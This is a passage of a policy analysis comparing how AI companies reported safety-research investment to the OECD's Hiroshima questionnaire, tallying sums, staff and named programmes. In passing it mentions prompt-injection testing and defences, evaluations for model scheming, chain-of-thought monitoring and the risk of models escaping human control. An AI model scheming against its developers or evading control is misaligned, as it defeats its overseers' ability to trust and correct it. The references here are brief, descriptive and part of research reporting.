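The grid looks quite different with the linked page than without it. The third column covers only the parts of the Hub that Anthropic named in Section 6.

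| Field | Section 6 of the report, April 2025 | Linked parts of the Hub, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None | Grants of $10,000 to $50,000 each for economic research; no total |
| Staff | None | None |
| Computing power | None | None; free Claude credits of unstated value |
| Share of a total | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | None, only titles of Hub sections | Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science Team, Responsible Scaling Policy, Economic Index and others |
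| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site, "2025" in the PDF copy | Date of last update only |
| Report or link | Link, for all four answers | Not applicable |

The linked page therefore makes the answer much more specific about activities. A reader can look up the two teams' publications, or read the Economic Index, Anthropic's regular analysis of how people use Claude at work. The page adds nothing to the report about resources for Anthropic's own safety research.

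### Two readings of an answer by link

Anthropic has a fair case for answering this way. The Hub lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, including the Hiroshima Code, the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and an accord on elections. Anthropic writes that their core requirements overlap considerably. Covering them all on one page saves the company from writing much the same text eight times and reduces the risk of inconsistencies. The page also gives more detail than most people would type into an online form. Because the company keeps it up to date, it is more useful than a paragraph from April 2025 to someone who wants to know what Anthropic does now.

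Anthropic also answered by referring to the Hub in *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. The question was about its whistleblowing policy, and the company added that it expected to share more soon.

But the page serves eight purposes, so it does not answer any one question closely. Under each heading in the Hub, Anthropic lists the commitments the text relates to. Under "Risk Identification", the part it named first in answer 6a, it lists only the Seoul commitments, not the Hiroshima Code. The OECD had asked how the company advances research and investment, but the text there explains which dangers the company looks for. Readers have to work out which sentences are relevant, and two careful readers could disagree.

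The other objection is that Anthropic can rewrite the page at any time. The page's text has changed while its address has stayed the same, which is harder to notice than a broken link. Someone who suspected that Anthropic had departed from its answers would first have to find out what the Hub contained in April 2025.

### How the page changed

Anthropic updated the same page on 23 July 2026, and comparing it with the August 2025 copy shows how much an answer that relies on a link can change in 11 months.

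| Part of the Hub | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Identification | Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomous AI research | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields |
| Public Report on AI Systems | Model reports, scaling policy, research, user guides | Also Risk Reports every three to six months, open to outside review |
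| Transparency of AI Generation | Continuing work with industry and academia on watermarks | Past work with them, and preparation to comply with the law |
| Public Benefit Research and Support | Customer examples, research credits, a university contribution | Also a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and $150 million for Claude Corps |
| Economic Impact Research | Grants of $10,000 to $50,000 | Also a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund |

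The three sums in the last two rows add up to $550 million. Anyone who follows the links in answer 6d of the April 2025 report today will find all three, and could easily mistake them for part of what Anthropic reported that spring. None of them was in the August 2025 copy, and Anthropic did not announce the Economic Futures Research Fund until June 2026.

They are also not investments in making Claude safer. The Gates partnership covers health, education and economic mobility over four years, and its $200 million includes Claude credits and technical support as well as grants. Claude Corps will train 1,000 early-career people and pay them to work at American non-profits for a year. The Economic Futures Research Fund is closer to the subject of Section 6 because it will pay for large trials and evaluations of public policies that might help people through the economic changes AI brings. It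 counts as an input figure for research on socio-economic risks, but it is a commitment, and Anthropic does not state over how many years it will spend the money.

Anthropic also removed material. In 2025, it described Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which it gathered principles from a range of people and used them to train a sample model. By July 2026, it had replaced this passage with a reference to Claude's Constitution, a document on the values the company wants Claude to have. It had also dropped election integrity from the research subjects in "Public Benefit Research and Support". Anthropic may well have continued its election work, since it still discussed election testing elsewhere on the page.

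Anthropic barely changed the sentences about its own safety research. It added "economic" to the list of subjects on which it regularly publishes, and kept the wording about research on emergent risks. It still wrote that it was "launching an initiative" to fund outside evaluations, almost a year after using the same words. All of these sentences would still be true if the safety teams could have doubled or halved in size in that time, which is also the problem with the unchanged paragraph from the invented company Alder.

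Anthropic partly remedies this by archiving older versions of the page. By July 2026 the page listed one for each half-year since January 2025, and the earliest covers April 2025, when the company filed its report. A half-yearly copy may not match the page as it stood on a particular day that month, but it is far better than nothing. However, the links in the report lead to the live page, and a reader would have to know to look for the archive at the bottom. Linking to a dated copy would have given readers a fixed text and kept nearly all the convenience of answering by link.

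### The 2026 report

The OECD published Anthropic's second report on 2 October 2026. Its text was not accessible, so it is unknown which areas Anthropic ticked in question 28, what it wrote in 28.A, or whether it gave any input figure.

Because the checkboxes are compulsory, Anthropic could not completely repeat its 2025 answers. The OECD's own copy should at least record the areas that Anthropic chose, whatever later happens to the Hub. Anthropic could still have put a link to the Hub in 28.A. If it did, the July 2026 version of the Hub would name two research teams, an initiative to fund outside evaluations, and partnerships with government institutes, which match several of the examples that the OECD gives in 28.A. It would not give the number of people in either team or the amount that Anthropic has paid for evaluations.

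## What OpenAI and Google answered

OpenAI and Google wrote most of their 2025 answers in the form itself, whereas Anthropic had referred readers to a web page. Their reports are about three times as long as Anthropic's and list many programmes and partnerships. They also give four sums of money, none of which is for either company's own safety research.

### OpenAI's four answers

OpenAI (2025) gave its longest answer in Section 6 to question 6a, on research and investment in the listed areas. It wrote that it invests "heavily" in internal research on deploying frontier models safely, and described four lines of work:

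- **Robustness and red teaming.** Dedicated teams look for ways in which the models fail, including through prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads).
- **Transparency and interpretability.** OpenAI linked to two pieces of research. In one, a language model wrote explanations of what single neurons in another model do. In the other, researchers extracted recognisable concepts from GPT-4.
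- **Bias and fairness.** OpenAI tests for differences between demographic groups and linked to a study of fairness in ChatGPT.
- **Misuse and abuse.** OpenAI studies how people might use its models for harm, and referred to its reports on influence operations that it had disrupted.

Under a second heading, on outside research, it listed "grants and fellowships", partnerships with academic laboratories and non-profits, and challenge programmes, but did not name any recipient, laboratory or challenge. The internal part is more specific because a reader can look up the studies, but it gives no headcount for the "dedicated teams" and no amount for "heavily". The word "alignment" does not appear in Section 6, which is odd for a company that had made a famous promise about alignment research less than two years earlier.

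For question 6b, on content provenance, OpenAI referred readers to its answer to question 5b, which covers the same subject. There, OpenAI described its seat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a standard for signed records of where an image or video came from. It also described watermarks for audio and video, and its work with a NIST task force on synthetic content.

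OpenAI gave the same one-line reference to 5b in answer to question 6c, on joint projects and investments in safety research. This looks like a mistake, since nothing in 5b concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. The OECD's check for completeness does not catch references to the wrong answer. OpenAI had good material for 6c in Section 1 of the same report, where it mentioned agreements of August 2024 with the American and British AI safety institutes on research and testing. It also mentioned tests of its o1 model by METR and by Apollo Research, which looked for scheming (a model secretly working against its developers' intentions).

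Question 6d asks about socio-economic and environmental risks. OpenAI wrote that it had joined academic discussions and research projects on the economic effects of AI, much of it "in preliminary stages". It also said that its Chief Economist, who joined in November 2024, had set up work on how AI affects individuals, organisations and communities. It did not mention environmental risks. In response to question 7a, which asks about benefits, OpenAI referred back to this answer. Anthropic also used one text for both harms and benefits.

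### Two million dollars and a hundred testers

OpenAI's report gives only one sum, in 5b, so the references in 6b and 6c both lead to it. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund "to support AI education and understanding". The fund supports organisations such as AARP, an American association for older people, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that works on democracy. OpenAI did not say how much of the $2 million it contributed or over what period the fund would spend it.

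The $2 million goes to people outside OpenAI, to teach people about AI. It may help voters recognise a fake video, but it does not pay for research on how to make a model safe. Someone who collected "safety investment" figures from Section 6 and followed the reference in 6c would still record $2 million as OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI gave a better input figure in Section 1. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. Some had access to versions of the model over several months. The figure counts the people who did safety work on a particular product, but not the hours they worked. OpenAI gave less information about any of its own teams.

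| Field | OpenAI's Section 6, with answer 5b | Rest of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2 million for AI education, jointly with Microsoft | Cybersecurity grants and bug bounties, no amounts |
| Staff | None | More than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o |
| Computing power | None | None |
| Share of a total | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | Red Teaming Network, studies by link, Societal Resilience Fund, C2PA | Preparedness Framework, Cybersecurity Grant Program and others |
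| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site; no period for the $2 million | Several months of testing before the GPT-4o launch |
| Report or link | In the report, with links to examples | Mostly in the report |

OpenAI could have filled in more of the money field with figures it had already published. In December 2023 it had announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning very capable AI, including a $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In June 2023 it had announced $1 million for its Cybersecurity Grant Program, and in May 2023 ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. The report names the cybersecurity programme and links to a page on the public-input grants, but gives neither amount, and it mentions the alignment grants only as "grants and fellowships".

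The OECD's ban on confidential information can't explain why the amounts are missing, because OpenAI had published all three itself. A simpler explanation is that the form didn't ask for amounts and nobody looked them up.

### The pledge of 20% of computing power

The most important omission concerns OpenAI's own research. On 5 July 2023, the company announced a team to work on superalignment, its term for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

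Few AI companies have made a public commitment on safety as definite as OpenAI's, which would have at least partly filled the fields for computing power, share and period. It was still less definite than it sounded. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, so nobody outside the company could convert the 20% into a number of chips. The 20% also applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the commitment would cover only 2% of it. OpenAI promised the computing power "over the next four years" without saying how much the team would get in any one year.

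In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike posted that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge comes from a departing leader and anonymous sources. OpenAI has usage records that could show whether it did.

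OpenAI's Hiroshima report came out 11 months later and doesn't mention the pledge, the team or the team's end. By its own terms, the pledge ran until July 2027, so it was still in force when OpenAI filed the report. This weakens the possible defense that the OECD asks how a company "advances" research, in the present tense, and the team no longer existed. Keeping the pledge would have given OpenAI an excellent answer to 6a. If it had dropped or replaced the pledge, it could have explained what it did instead in the form's optional comments box, which it left blank.

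Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI, co-wrote both of the interpretability studies that the company cited as examples of its current research. Readers who did not already know they had left could not tell from OpenAI's answer.

### Google's four answers

In its answer to 6a, Google said it had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI. It listed three recent areas of focus: the possible effects of new capabilities, such as AI agents that act on their own; emerging risks, including cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, misinformation, health equity and privacy; and misuse of generative AI, including attempts by government-backed groups. It also described the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme it had founded with other companies.

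Google's count of 300 papers measures research output, not the resources put into it, and is hard to interpret even as a measure of output. Google gave no starting year, so the rate of publication is unknown. In answer 4g, it described "many" of the papers as relevant to addressing or managing risk, which implies that some are not.

Google did not mention interpretability in Section 6, although the question includes it. This understates its work, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had an interpretability team that in 2024 released Gemma Scope, a large set of tools for studying what happens inside Google's open models. Google put a more relevant item in Section 2, where it referred to a Google DeepMind paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence that covers misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Someone who read only Section 6, on safety research, would miss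 it.

For 6b, Google reported that it sits on the C2PA steering committee and has released the code of SynthID Text, its text-watermarking tool, so other developers can use it. This is a good answer because anyone can check that the code exists and try it.

For 6c, Google wrote that it pursues joint research on the effects of AI on children and vulnerable groups, misinformation, equity, human rights and democratic values. These topics closely match the examples in Action 8 of the Code of Conduct, and Google did not name a project for any of them. It did name its Academic Research Awards, whose 2024 winners it had announced that October. The programme covers climate change, education, quantum computing, the societal impact of AI, digital safety and computing infrastructure. Google did not give the number of awards or their value, and a total would not show how much went to AI safety because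 much of the programme is unrelated to it.

For 6d, Google cited a study of the lifetime emissions of its own AI chips, and how these improved between generations, as an example of its environmental research. It did not mention jobs, wages or inequality. OpenAI answered the economic part of the question but not the environmental part.

### The AI Safety Fund

Google cited the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI did not, though OpenAI helped found it. The fund is a programme of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. The Forum announced the fund that October, with more than $10 million from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the philanthropists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund makes grants to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups to develop better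 ways of testing frontier models, including for dangerous capabilities.

Google wrote in answer 1f that the fund was "initially funded with $10 million". In 6a it left out the amount and referred readers to answer 1h, which does not mention the fund, so readers have to search the report to connect the programme with its budget.

The $10 million is the total from all the donors, and the announcement did not break it down. If, for example, the four companies had paid equal parts and the philanthropists nothing, Google's part would have been $2.5 million. The $10 million is also an initial sum with no stated period, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate. The money is for outsiders, so a grant to a university may produce tests that Google later uses, but it doesn't pay Google's own safety staff.

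Anyone adding up the companies' reports could also count the fund more than once. If all four founders reported it as "$10 million", the total would come to $40 million for a single fund of a little over $10 million. To prevent this, each company would have to report how much it paid and in what year.

### Other sums in Google's report

Google's two other sums are in Section 7, on human and global interests. It had committed $120 million to AI education and training around the world, and had launched a $25 million open call for organisations that use AI towards the UN's development goals. The education money is 12 times the initial size of the AI Safety Fund but, like OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund, it goes to public understanding and skills rather than safety research.

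One passage comes close to a figure for labour. Google wrote in 1f that some groups worked full-time on outside tests of its Gemini 1.5 model and others worked one to two days a week. It did not give the number of groups or weeks, so readers cannot estimate how many person-days the tests took.

| Field | Google's Section 6 | Rest of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None in the text; the AI Safety Fund appears without its amount | $10 million for the AI Safety Fund, all donors; $120 million for education; $25 million for development goals |
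| Staff | None | None; outside testers' days per week, without their number |
| Computing power | None | None |
| Share of a total | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | More than 300 papers, AI Safety Fund, SynthID Text, Academic Research Awards | Frontier Safety Framework, Secure AI Framework, Vulnerability Reward Program and others |
| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site; no period for the papers | No period for any of the three sums |
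| Report or link | In the report, with references to outside pages | Mostly in the report |

The Google PDF is dated 22 April 2025, but the date on the OECD's site is 18 April. There is a similar small mismatch in Anthropic's case.

### What Google had already published

Google's report added little to what was already public. The count of 300 papers and the $120 million had appeared in Google's annual report on responsible AI that February, and the AI Safety Fund had been public for 18 months. Google had also used similar general language before. In a copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page from February 2025, the laboratory describes itself as helping the field of AI safety by "investing in, and prioritising" research. This wording is closer to Action 8 than anything Google wrote in Section 6, where it never claimed to prioritise safety research.

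Some public information was more informative than anything in Google's answer to 6a. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. These rates do not show the team's size or how many people it added, but they do show that a team of the company's own safety researchers was growing.

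The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI "primarily" direct their technical safety research at the stage before deployment, such as alignment and testing. The OECD reports are of little use for testing this claim. OpenAI and Google both described work of that kind in 6a, and both also described tracking misuse of released models, but neither gave the share of its effort that goes to each stage.

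### The 2026 reports

The OECD register lists 2026 reports from "OpenAI Opco, LLC" and from the unnamed American organisation that is probably Google. It does not show their answers, including what they ticked in question 28 or wrote in 28.A.

The 2025 answers provide a baseline for the new form. The table below compares them with the eight areas the OECD names in question 28. It shows which boxes the earlier answers would support ticking, which may differ from the boxes the companies ticked.

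| Area in question 28 | OpenAI's 2025 Section 6 | Google's 2025 Section 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Tests for prompt injection | Research on cybersecurity and adversarial use |
| Safety | Tests of content safety, study of misuse | Research on dangerous capabilities |
| Data quality and representativeness | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Information integrity | Reports on influence operations | Research on misinformation |
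| System performance and outcomes | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Explainability or interpretability | Two linked studies | Nothing specific |
| Transparency | Named together with interpretability | Text watermarking |
| Robustness or reliability | Red teaming | New red-teaming methods |

A tick from Google for interpretability would probably reflect a fuller answer, since the work already existed in 2025. A tick from either company for system performance would give readers very little information about safety. Both companies would have to put fairness, which OpenAI covered under a separate heading in 2025, under "Other" or in the text of 28.A.

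The register lists OpenAI's 2025 report under "OpenAI" and its 2026 report under the operating company. The change affects how to read any sum OpenAI gives, because the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, is a separate body. In October 2025 the foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on resilience to AI. If that figure appears in an answer from the operating company, a reader should ask whose money it is, over how many years it will be spent, and how much of it will go to anything other than health.

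Google had new research to report by 2026. On 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced joint research with the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. They planned to work on ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and on models that harm people's wellbeing while correctly following instructions. Both topics would suit 28.A. They also planned to simulate real-world tasks to study AI's possible effects on the economy. This work fits question 29 and would fill the gap Google left in 6d.

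In its latest responsible AI report, Google (2026) also describes research on risks from "robotics and agentic AI". Its 2025 answer to 6a on the OECD's form included agents but not robotics.

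## What Microsoft and Amazon answered

Microsoft's 60-page report was the longest of the first round. Amazon filed its 23-page report half a year later, on 31 October 2025 (a PDF copy is dated 4 November). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, both companies gave sums of money in Section 6 itself. The largest sum is unrelated to AI safety, and none is for either company's own safety research.

### Microsoft's research groups

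Microsoft (2025) used about 2,000 words to answer question 6a, on research and investment in the listed areas. It formed the AI & Society research network in 2023 to study how AI and society affect each other. It then started a fellows programme, in which 24 outside scholars and experts joined Microsoft's researchers in 13 collaborations. The Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a team in Microsoft Research, studies how to measure AI risks and has studied whether red-teaming results can be used to compare two systems meaningfully. The AI Frontiers lab, set up in 2024, develops core AI technology and has published a platform for testing the safety of AI systems that run code.

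Microsoft also reported some findings, which OpenAI and Google rarely did. In 2025, its researchers and academic colleagues built a benchmark for prompt injection and found two promising defences, one that helps the model distinguish the user's request from outside text and one that reminds it not to follow instructions in that text. In another study, of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, the researchers recommended making it clear that the system is not human and directing users to other help when a sensitive subject comes up. Microsoft said that such work informs the guidance it gives its engineers.

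Microsoft supports outside researchers through two programmes. In January 2024, it announced its support for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the US National Science Foundation that gives American academics and non-profits access to computing and data. Microsoft committed $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service, and had made 38 grants by the time of the report. Its other programme, Accelerating Foundation Models Research, gives academics access to large models on Azure. Participants from more than 123 institutions in 19 countries have published over 300 papers. Microsoft did not state the value of this access.

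In its answer to question 6b, on content provenance, Microsoft wrote that it co-founded C2PA, the standards coalition that OpenAI and Google also cited, and has co-chaired it since the beginning. Its Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on responsible AI, is studying how well provenance techniques for images, video and audio withstand attack. Microsoft gave no budget or completion date for the study.

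For 6c, on joint projects and investments in safety research, Microsoft repeated six paragraphs from its answer to 6a almost word for word. The copied passage ends with a promise to summarise some of the research "below", but no summary follows in 6c. Microsoft probably wrote the passage originally for another document, because it refers to a "Measurement section" that the OECD's form does not have.

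In answer to 6d, on socio-economic and environmental risks, Microsoft mostly described ways to use AI for sustainability, such as models that help researchers design new materials. Only one of the five "plays" in its sustainability playbook concerns the footprint of its data centres. Under that play, Microsoft mentioned low-carbon building materials and an agreement with the investment firm Brookfield to add 10.5 gigawatts of renewable energy to the grid. On labour, it said that a philanthropic programme had trained over 14 million people in digital and AI skills, but it described no research on whether AI will put people out of work. It finished with Fairlearn, a toolkit from 2020 for checking whether a system treats groups of people unequally, which would have fitted 6a better.

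### Amazon's grants

Amazon (2025) said that its report focused on Nova, its own family of models, but in 6a it wrote almost entirely about money for other organisations. It gave four sums in about 250 words:

- $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, which Amazon and the NSF funded jointly;
- $5 million in computing credits for the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, to develop ways of evaluating the safety of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models;
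- £5 million for the Alignment Project, an international effort under the UK AI Security Institute;
- about $1 million for fairness projects, as part of the Amazon Research Awards.

Amazon's answer to 6a is the most informative from any of the five large American developers, because it gives a recipient and a purpose for each sum. Amazon also reported that the fairness programme had supported 70 faculty members at more than 40 institutions and produced 283 publications. The amount and duration Amazon gave work out to an average of about $6.7 million a year.

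Amazon did not say when the three years began, so the programme may have finished long before the report. It also did not say how the $20 million was split between it and the NSF. In 6c, it described the same collaboration as "a $20 million investment", without repeating that the two had funded it jointly. Amazon mentioned the £5 million in the same sentence as the $5 million in credits, but did not say whether the £5 million was also in credits. It said it had "committed" both sums, but not whether it had spent them.

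Amazon ended its answer to 6a with its University Hubs, which are partnerships with 14 institutions, including Columbia University and the Max Planck Institute. The hubs have funded more than 120 research projects and 65 PhD fellowships since 2021. Amazon did not say how many of these concerned AI safety.

Amazon's answer to 6b is one sentence about its work in C2PA. It gave more useful information in Section 5, where it described invisible watermarks in the images and videos that Nova models generate and a nearly imperceptible one in the generated speech.

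Amazon came closest to describing its own safety research in its answer to 6c. It named an artificial general intelligence laboratory and a Trusted AI Challenge, and said both help to align its most capable models, but gave no headcount or budget for either. For its safety work on the Nova Premier model, it referred readers to another page. It was more specific in Section 2, where it reported that METR had evaluated Nova Premier's ability to automate AI research and that a specialist firm, Nemesys Insights, had assessed risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

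For 6d, Amazon gave many figures, all of them about the performance of its data centres:

- A new liquid-cooling system for AI chips cuts the energy that cooling machinery uses by up to 46% at peak times.
- New data-centre components provide 12% more computing power.
- Amazon's cloud business has a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, against an industry average of 1.25. This measure is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment, so Amazon's overhead is 15% and the average is 25%.

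Amazon also repeated its 2022 commitment to return more water to communities and the environment by 2030 than its data centres use. It mentioned no research on jobs or wages. Its social examples were grants for non-profits that use AI, including RAINN, an American organisation that runs crisis hotlines for victims of abuse.

### Length and specificity

Microsoft's Section 6 has roughly 3,000 words and Amazon's roughly 900. If length brought specificity about resources, Microsoft's answers should contain more input figures.

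One way to check is to list every team, programme, study, tool or partnership in Section 6 and count each once, however often the company mentions it, and then to sort the items into input figures and activity descriptions. For Microsoft, the count covers everything except a list of further examples at the end of 6c:

| Answer | Items | Input figures | Activity descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 23 | 2 | 21 |
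| 6b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6c | No new items | 0 | 0 |
| 6d | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | 3 | 31 |

The three input figures are the $20 million in Azure credits, the 24 outside fellows, and a $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya, on which Microsoft is working with G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. In typical activity descriptions, Microsoft writes that the Sociotechnical Alignment Center "continues to produce meaningful research and thought leadership in this area" and that the company formed the AI & Society network in 2023.

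Another reader might count 28 items by combining related studies, or 40 by splitting a laboratory's work into several. The number of input figures should barely change, because Microsoft gave so few candidates. The 10.5 gigawatts are generating capacity, and the 14 million people received training rather than doing research. Counting the 24 fellows is generous, since Microsoft did not say how much time they spent on their projects.

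By the same rule, Amazon's Section 6 has 20 items. Five of them include input figures: the four programmes with sums of money, and the University Hubs, with 65 PhD fellowships. Amazon gave more input figures than Microsoft in less than a third of the words.

Two companies can't settle the question in general, but the other reports in the round also suggest that length is a poor guide to a report's substance. In Bogen and colleagues' table, the second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which had marked whole sections "not applicable".

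Microsoft's long answer lets readers look up its benchmark for prompt injection, its documentation framework for datasets and models, and many of its papers, and judge the quality of the work themselves. Microsoft didn't say how many people did the work. In Section 1, it wrote that it established its AI Red Team in 2018 and that the team works independently of product teams, but it didn't give the team's size.

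The seven fields show the same pattern for both companies' Section 6:

| Field | Microsoft, April 2025 | Amazon, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million in Azure credits; $1 billion in Kenya, with G42 | $20 million with the NSF; $5 million in credits; £5 million; about $1 million |
| Staff | None of its own; 24 outside fellows | None of its own; 70 faculty members and 65 PhD fellowships with its support |
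| Computing power | Only as the dollar value of credits | Only as the dollar value of credits |
| Share of a total | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | AI & Society network, Sociotechnical Alignment Center, AI Frontiers lab, Fairlearn and many others | Fairness in AI, Alignment Project, University Hubs, Trusted AI Challenge and others |
| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site; 2024 for much of the research; none for the two sums | Q4 2025 on the OECD's site; three years for the fairness money, without a start date; since 2021 for the hubs |
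| Report or link | In the report, with references to outside pages | Mostly in the report; Nova Premier by link |

Microsoft and Amazon both gave figures for their funding of outside researchers but not for their internal safety research. A plausible reason is that a grant has an agreed amount and is usually announced publicly, so the person filling in the form can find the number quickly. To give a figure for internal work, a company would first have to decide which employees count as safety researchers.

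### What a total would contain

Both companies reported general work on security, product quality and sustainability alongside AI safety, so any total drawn from Section 6 is misleading, even where the individual amounts are accurate.

Microsoft's clearest example of product work is PromptWizard, a tool that rewrites prompts automatically to improve a model's performance on a task. Microsoft tested it on more than 45 tasks and reported that, across five datasets, average accuracy was 87% with 25 examples and 81.9% with five. These are the most precise results in Section 6, but Microsoft did not connect them with safety. The AI Frontiers lab is harder to classify because Microsoft set it up to advance what AI systems can do "in terms of capability, reliability, and efficiency", and its researchers also work on safety. Even if Microsoft had published the lab's budget, readers could not have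 counted all of it as safety spending.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit is leading a project with the US Secret Service and Germany's federal criminal police on how cybercriminals misuse AI. Europol, the EU's police agency, funds the project, so its budget would not count as Microsoft's investment. Amazon mentioned annual cybersecurity grants that "encompass" research on the security of generative AI, which suggests that they also cover other subjects. It gave neither the total nor the AI portion.

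Microsoft's and Amazon's answers to 6d are mostly about sustainability. The question asks about environmental risks, so efficient cooling and renewable energy belong in the answers, but neither is research on whether a model is dangerous. Amazon cited its power usage effectiveness of 1.15 twice, in 6d as a reduction of risk and in 7a as an environmental benefit of AI.

The six sums of money in the two Section 6 answers go to quite different things:

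| Sum | Company | Purpose | Money for AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Microsoft, with G42 | Digital infrastructure and services in Kenya | No |
| $20 million in credits | Microsoft | Computing for US researchers, in fields from drug discovery to AI safety | Partly, in an unknown proportion |
| $20 million | Amazon, with the NSF | Research on fairness in AI | Yes, as the Code of Conduct uses the term |
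| $5 million in credits | Amazon | Ways to evaluate the safety of foundation models | Yes |
| £5 million | Amazon | Alignment research | Yes |
| About $1 million | Amazon | Fairness projects at universities and non-profits | Yes, as the Code of Conduct uses the term |

Microsoft's sums add up to $1.02 billion, of which 98% is the Kenyan initiative. Amazon's add up to $26 million plus £5 million, or $46 million plus £5 million if the fairness programme is counted again where it reappears in 6c. Microsoft looks like by far the larger investor in AI safety only because of the Kenyan initiative, without which Amazon's total is larger.

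The two $20 million entries are also easy to confuse, since the NSF is involved in both. Microsoft listed seven groups of subjects for its grants, and only the last includes AI safety, together with privacy and security. Microsoft presumably values its credits, which are for its own product, at the price customers pay, but providing the computing may cost it less. The same may be true of Amazon's credits.

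A reader concerned mainly with severe risks, such as models that help people make weapons or that escape human control, would exclude the fairness funding. The remainder is Amazon's $5 million in credits, its £5 million for alignment research, and an unknown part of Microsoft's $20 million.

Adding figures from other sections would distort the picture further. In 7a, Microsoft reported $4.7 billion in grants, discounted software and services "over the past year" to support internet access and digital skills. That is 235 times the value of its Azure credits for researchers, for which it gave no period. In Section 5, Microsoft mentioned the $2 million fund for AI education that OpenAI had also reported, so a reader could count it twice.

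### What each company filed in 2026

The OECD published Microsoft's second report, for the third quarter, on 2 October 2026. The register does not show which areas Microsoft ticked in question 28 or what it wrote in 28.A, so it is unclear whether the company has added input figures.

Microsoft's 2025 answers would already support a tick in each of the eight areas that question 28 names, so ticks alone would add little. For example, its work on prompt injection covers security, PromptWizard covers system performance, and a study of the features inside a model that lead it to refuse requests covers interpretability. Any new information would have to come from 28.A.

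According to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, Microsoft launched an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents to widen research into priority risks. This was new material for 28.A, where the OECD gives partnerships of this kind as an example. Microsoft also says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it re-engineered its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its AI products, that year. That change concerns governance and belongs elsewhere on the form.

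IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft also helped to develop the 2026 questionnaire (version 2.0) as part of an informal task force led by the OECD. The publication also says that Microsoft considers the lack of consistent measurement a major gap in the sector, and argues that nobody can properly assess progress if every organisation measures in its own way. The same argument applies to spending on safety research.

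Amazon has not filed a 2026 report. In May 2026 the OECD listed it among the organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, but none of the 2026 entries in the 30 November copy of the register is under its name. One entry has no name, but it is probably Google's. The published pledge has no deadline, so Amazon could still keep it. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports annually, and Amazon's was 13 months old by 30 November.

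## What Japanese companies and smaller organisations answered

The table by Bogen and colleagues lists nine Japanese reports, each 10 to 18 pages long, and classes eight of the companies as large. Fujitsu, NEC and Preferred Networks interpreted the four questions in Section 6 very differently, and none of them gave an amount of money in that section.

### Fujitsu's partners and its state-funded project

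Fujitsu (2025), an IT group, wrote in answer to question 6a that it had "invested greatly" in technology for fairness and security. As evidence it mentioned conference papers, white papers, a fairness tool it open-sourced with the Linux Foundation, and the listing of its AI ethics tools in the OECD's catalogue. A reader can look up most of these, but "greatly" is as hard to interpret as OpenAI's "heavily".

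The most substantial project is Fujitsu's, reported in 6b, on content provenance. In 2024 the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a Japanese state agency that funds industrial research, selected the company to develop technology for analysing disinformation. Fujitsu explained in Section 5 that existing tools each look for one kind of fake, such as an altered video or a synthetic voice. Fujitsu and its partners in industry and academia want to build a platform that also gathers and weighs related evidence. The company said in the same answer that it does not currently use labels or watermarks.

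Neither answer gives the project's budget, its length, or Fujitsu's share of the cost. That share matters most for measuring investment. If NEDO pays for everything, the project is a Japanese public investment that Fujitsu carries out, but if Fujitsu adds its own researchers' time, part of the investment is the company's. Attributing the whole budget to Fujitsu could therefore count taxpayers' money as company investment.

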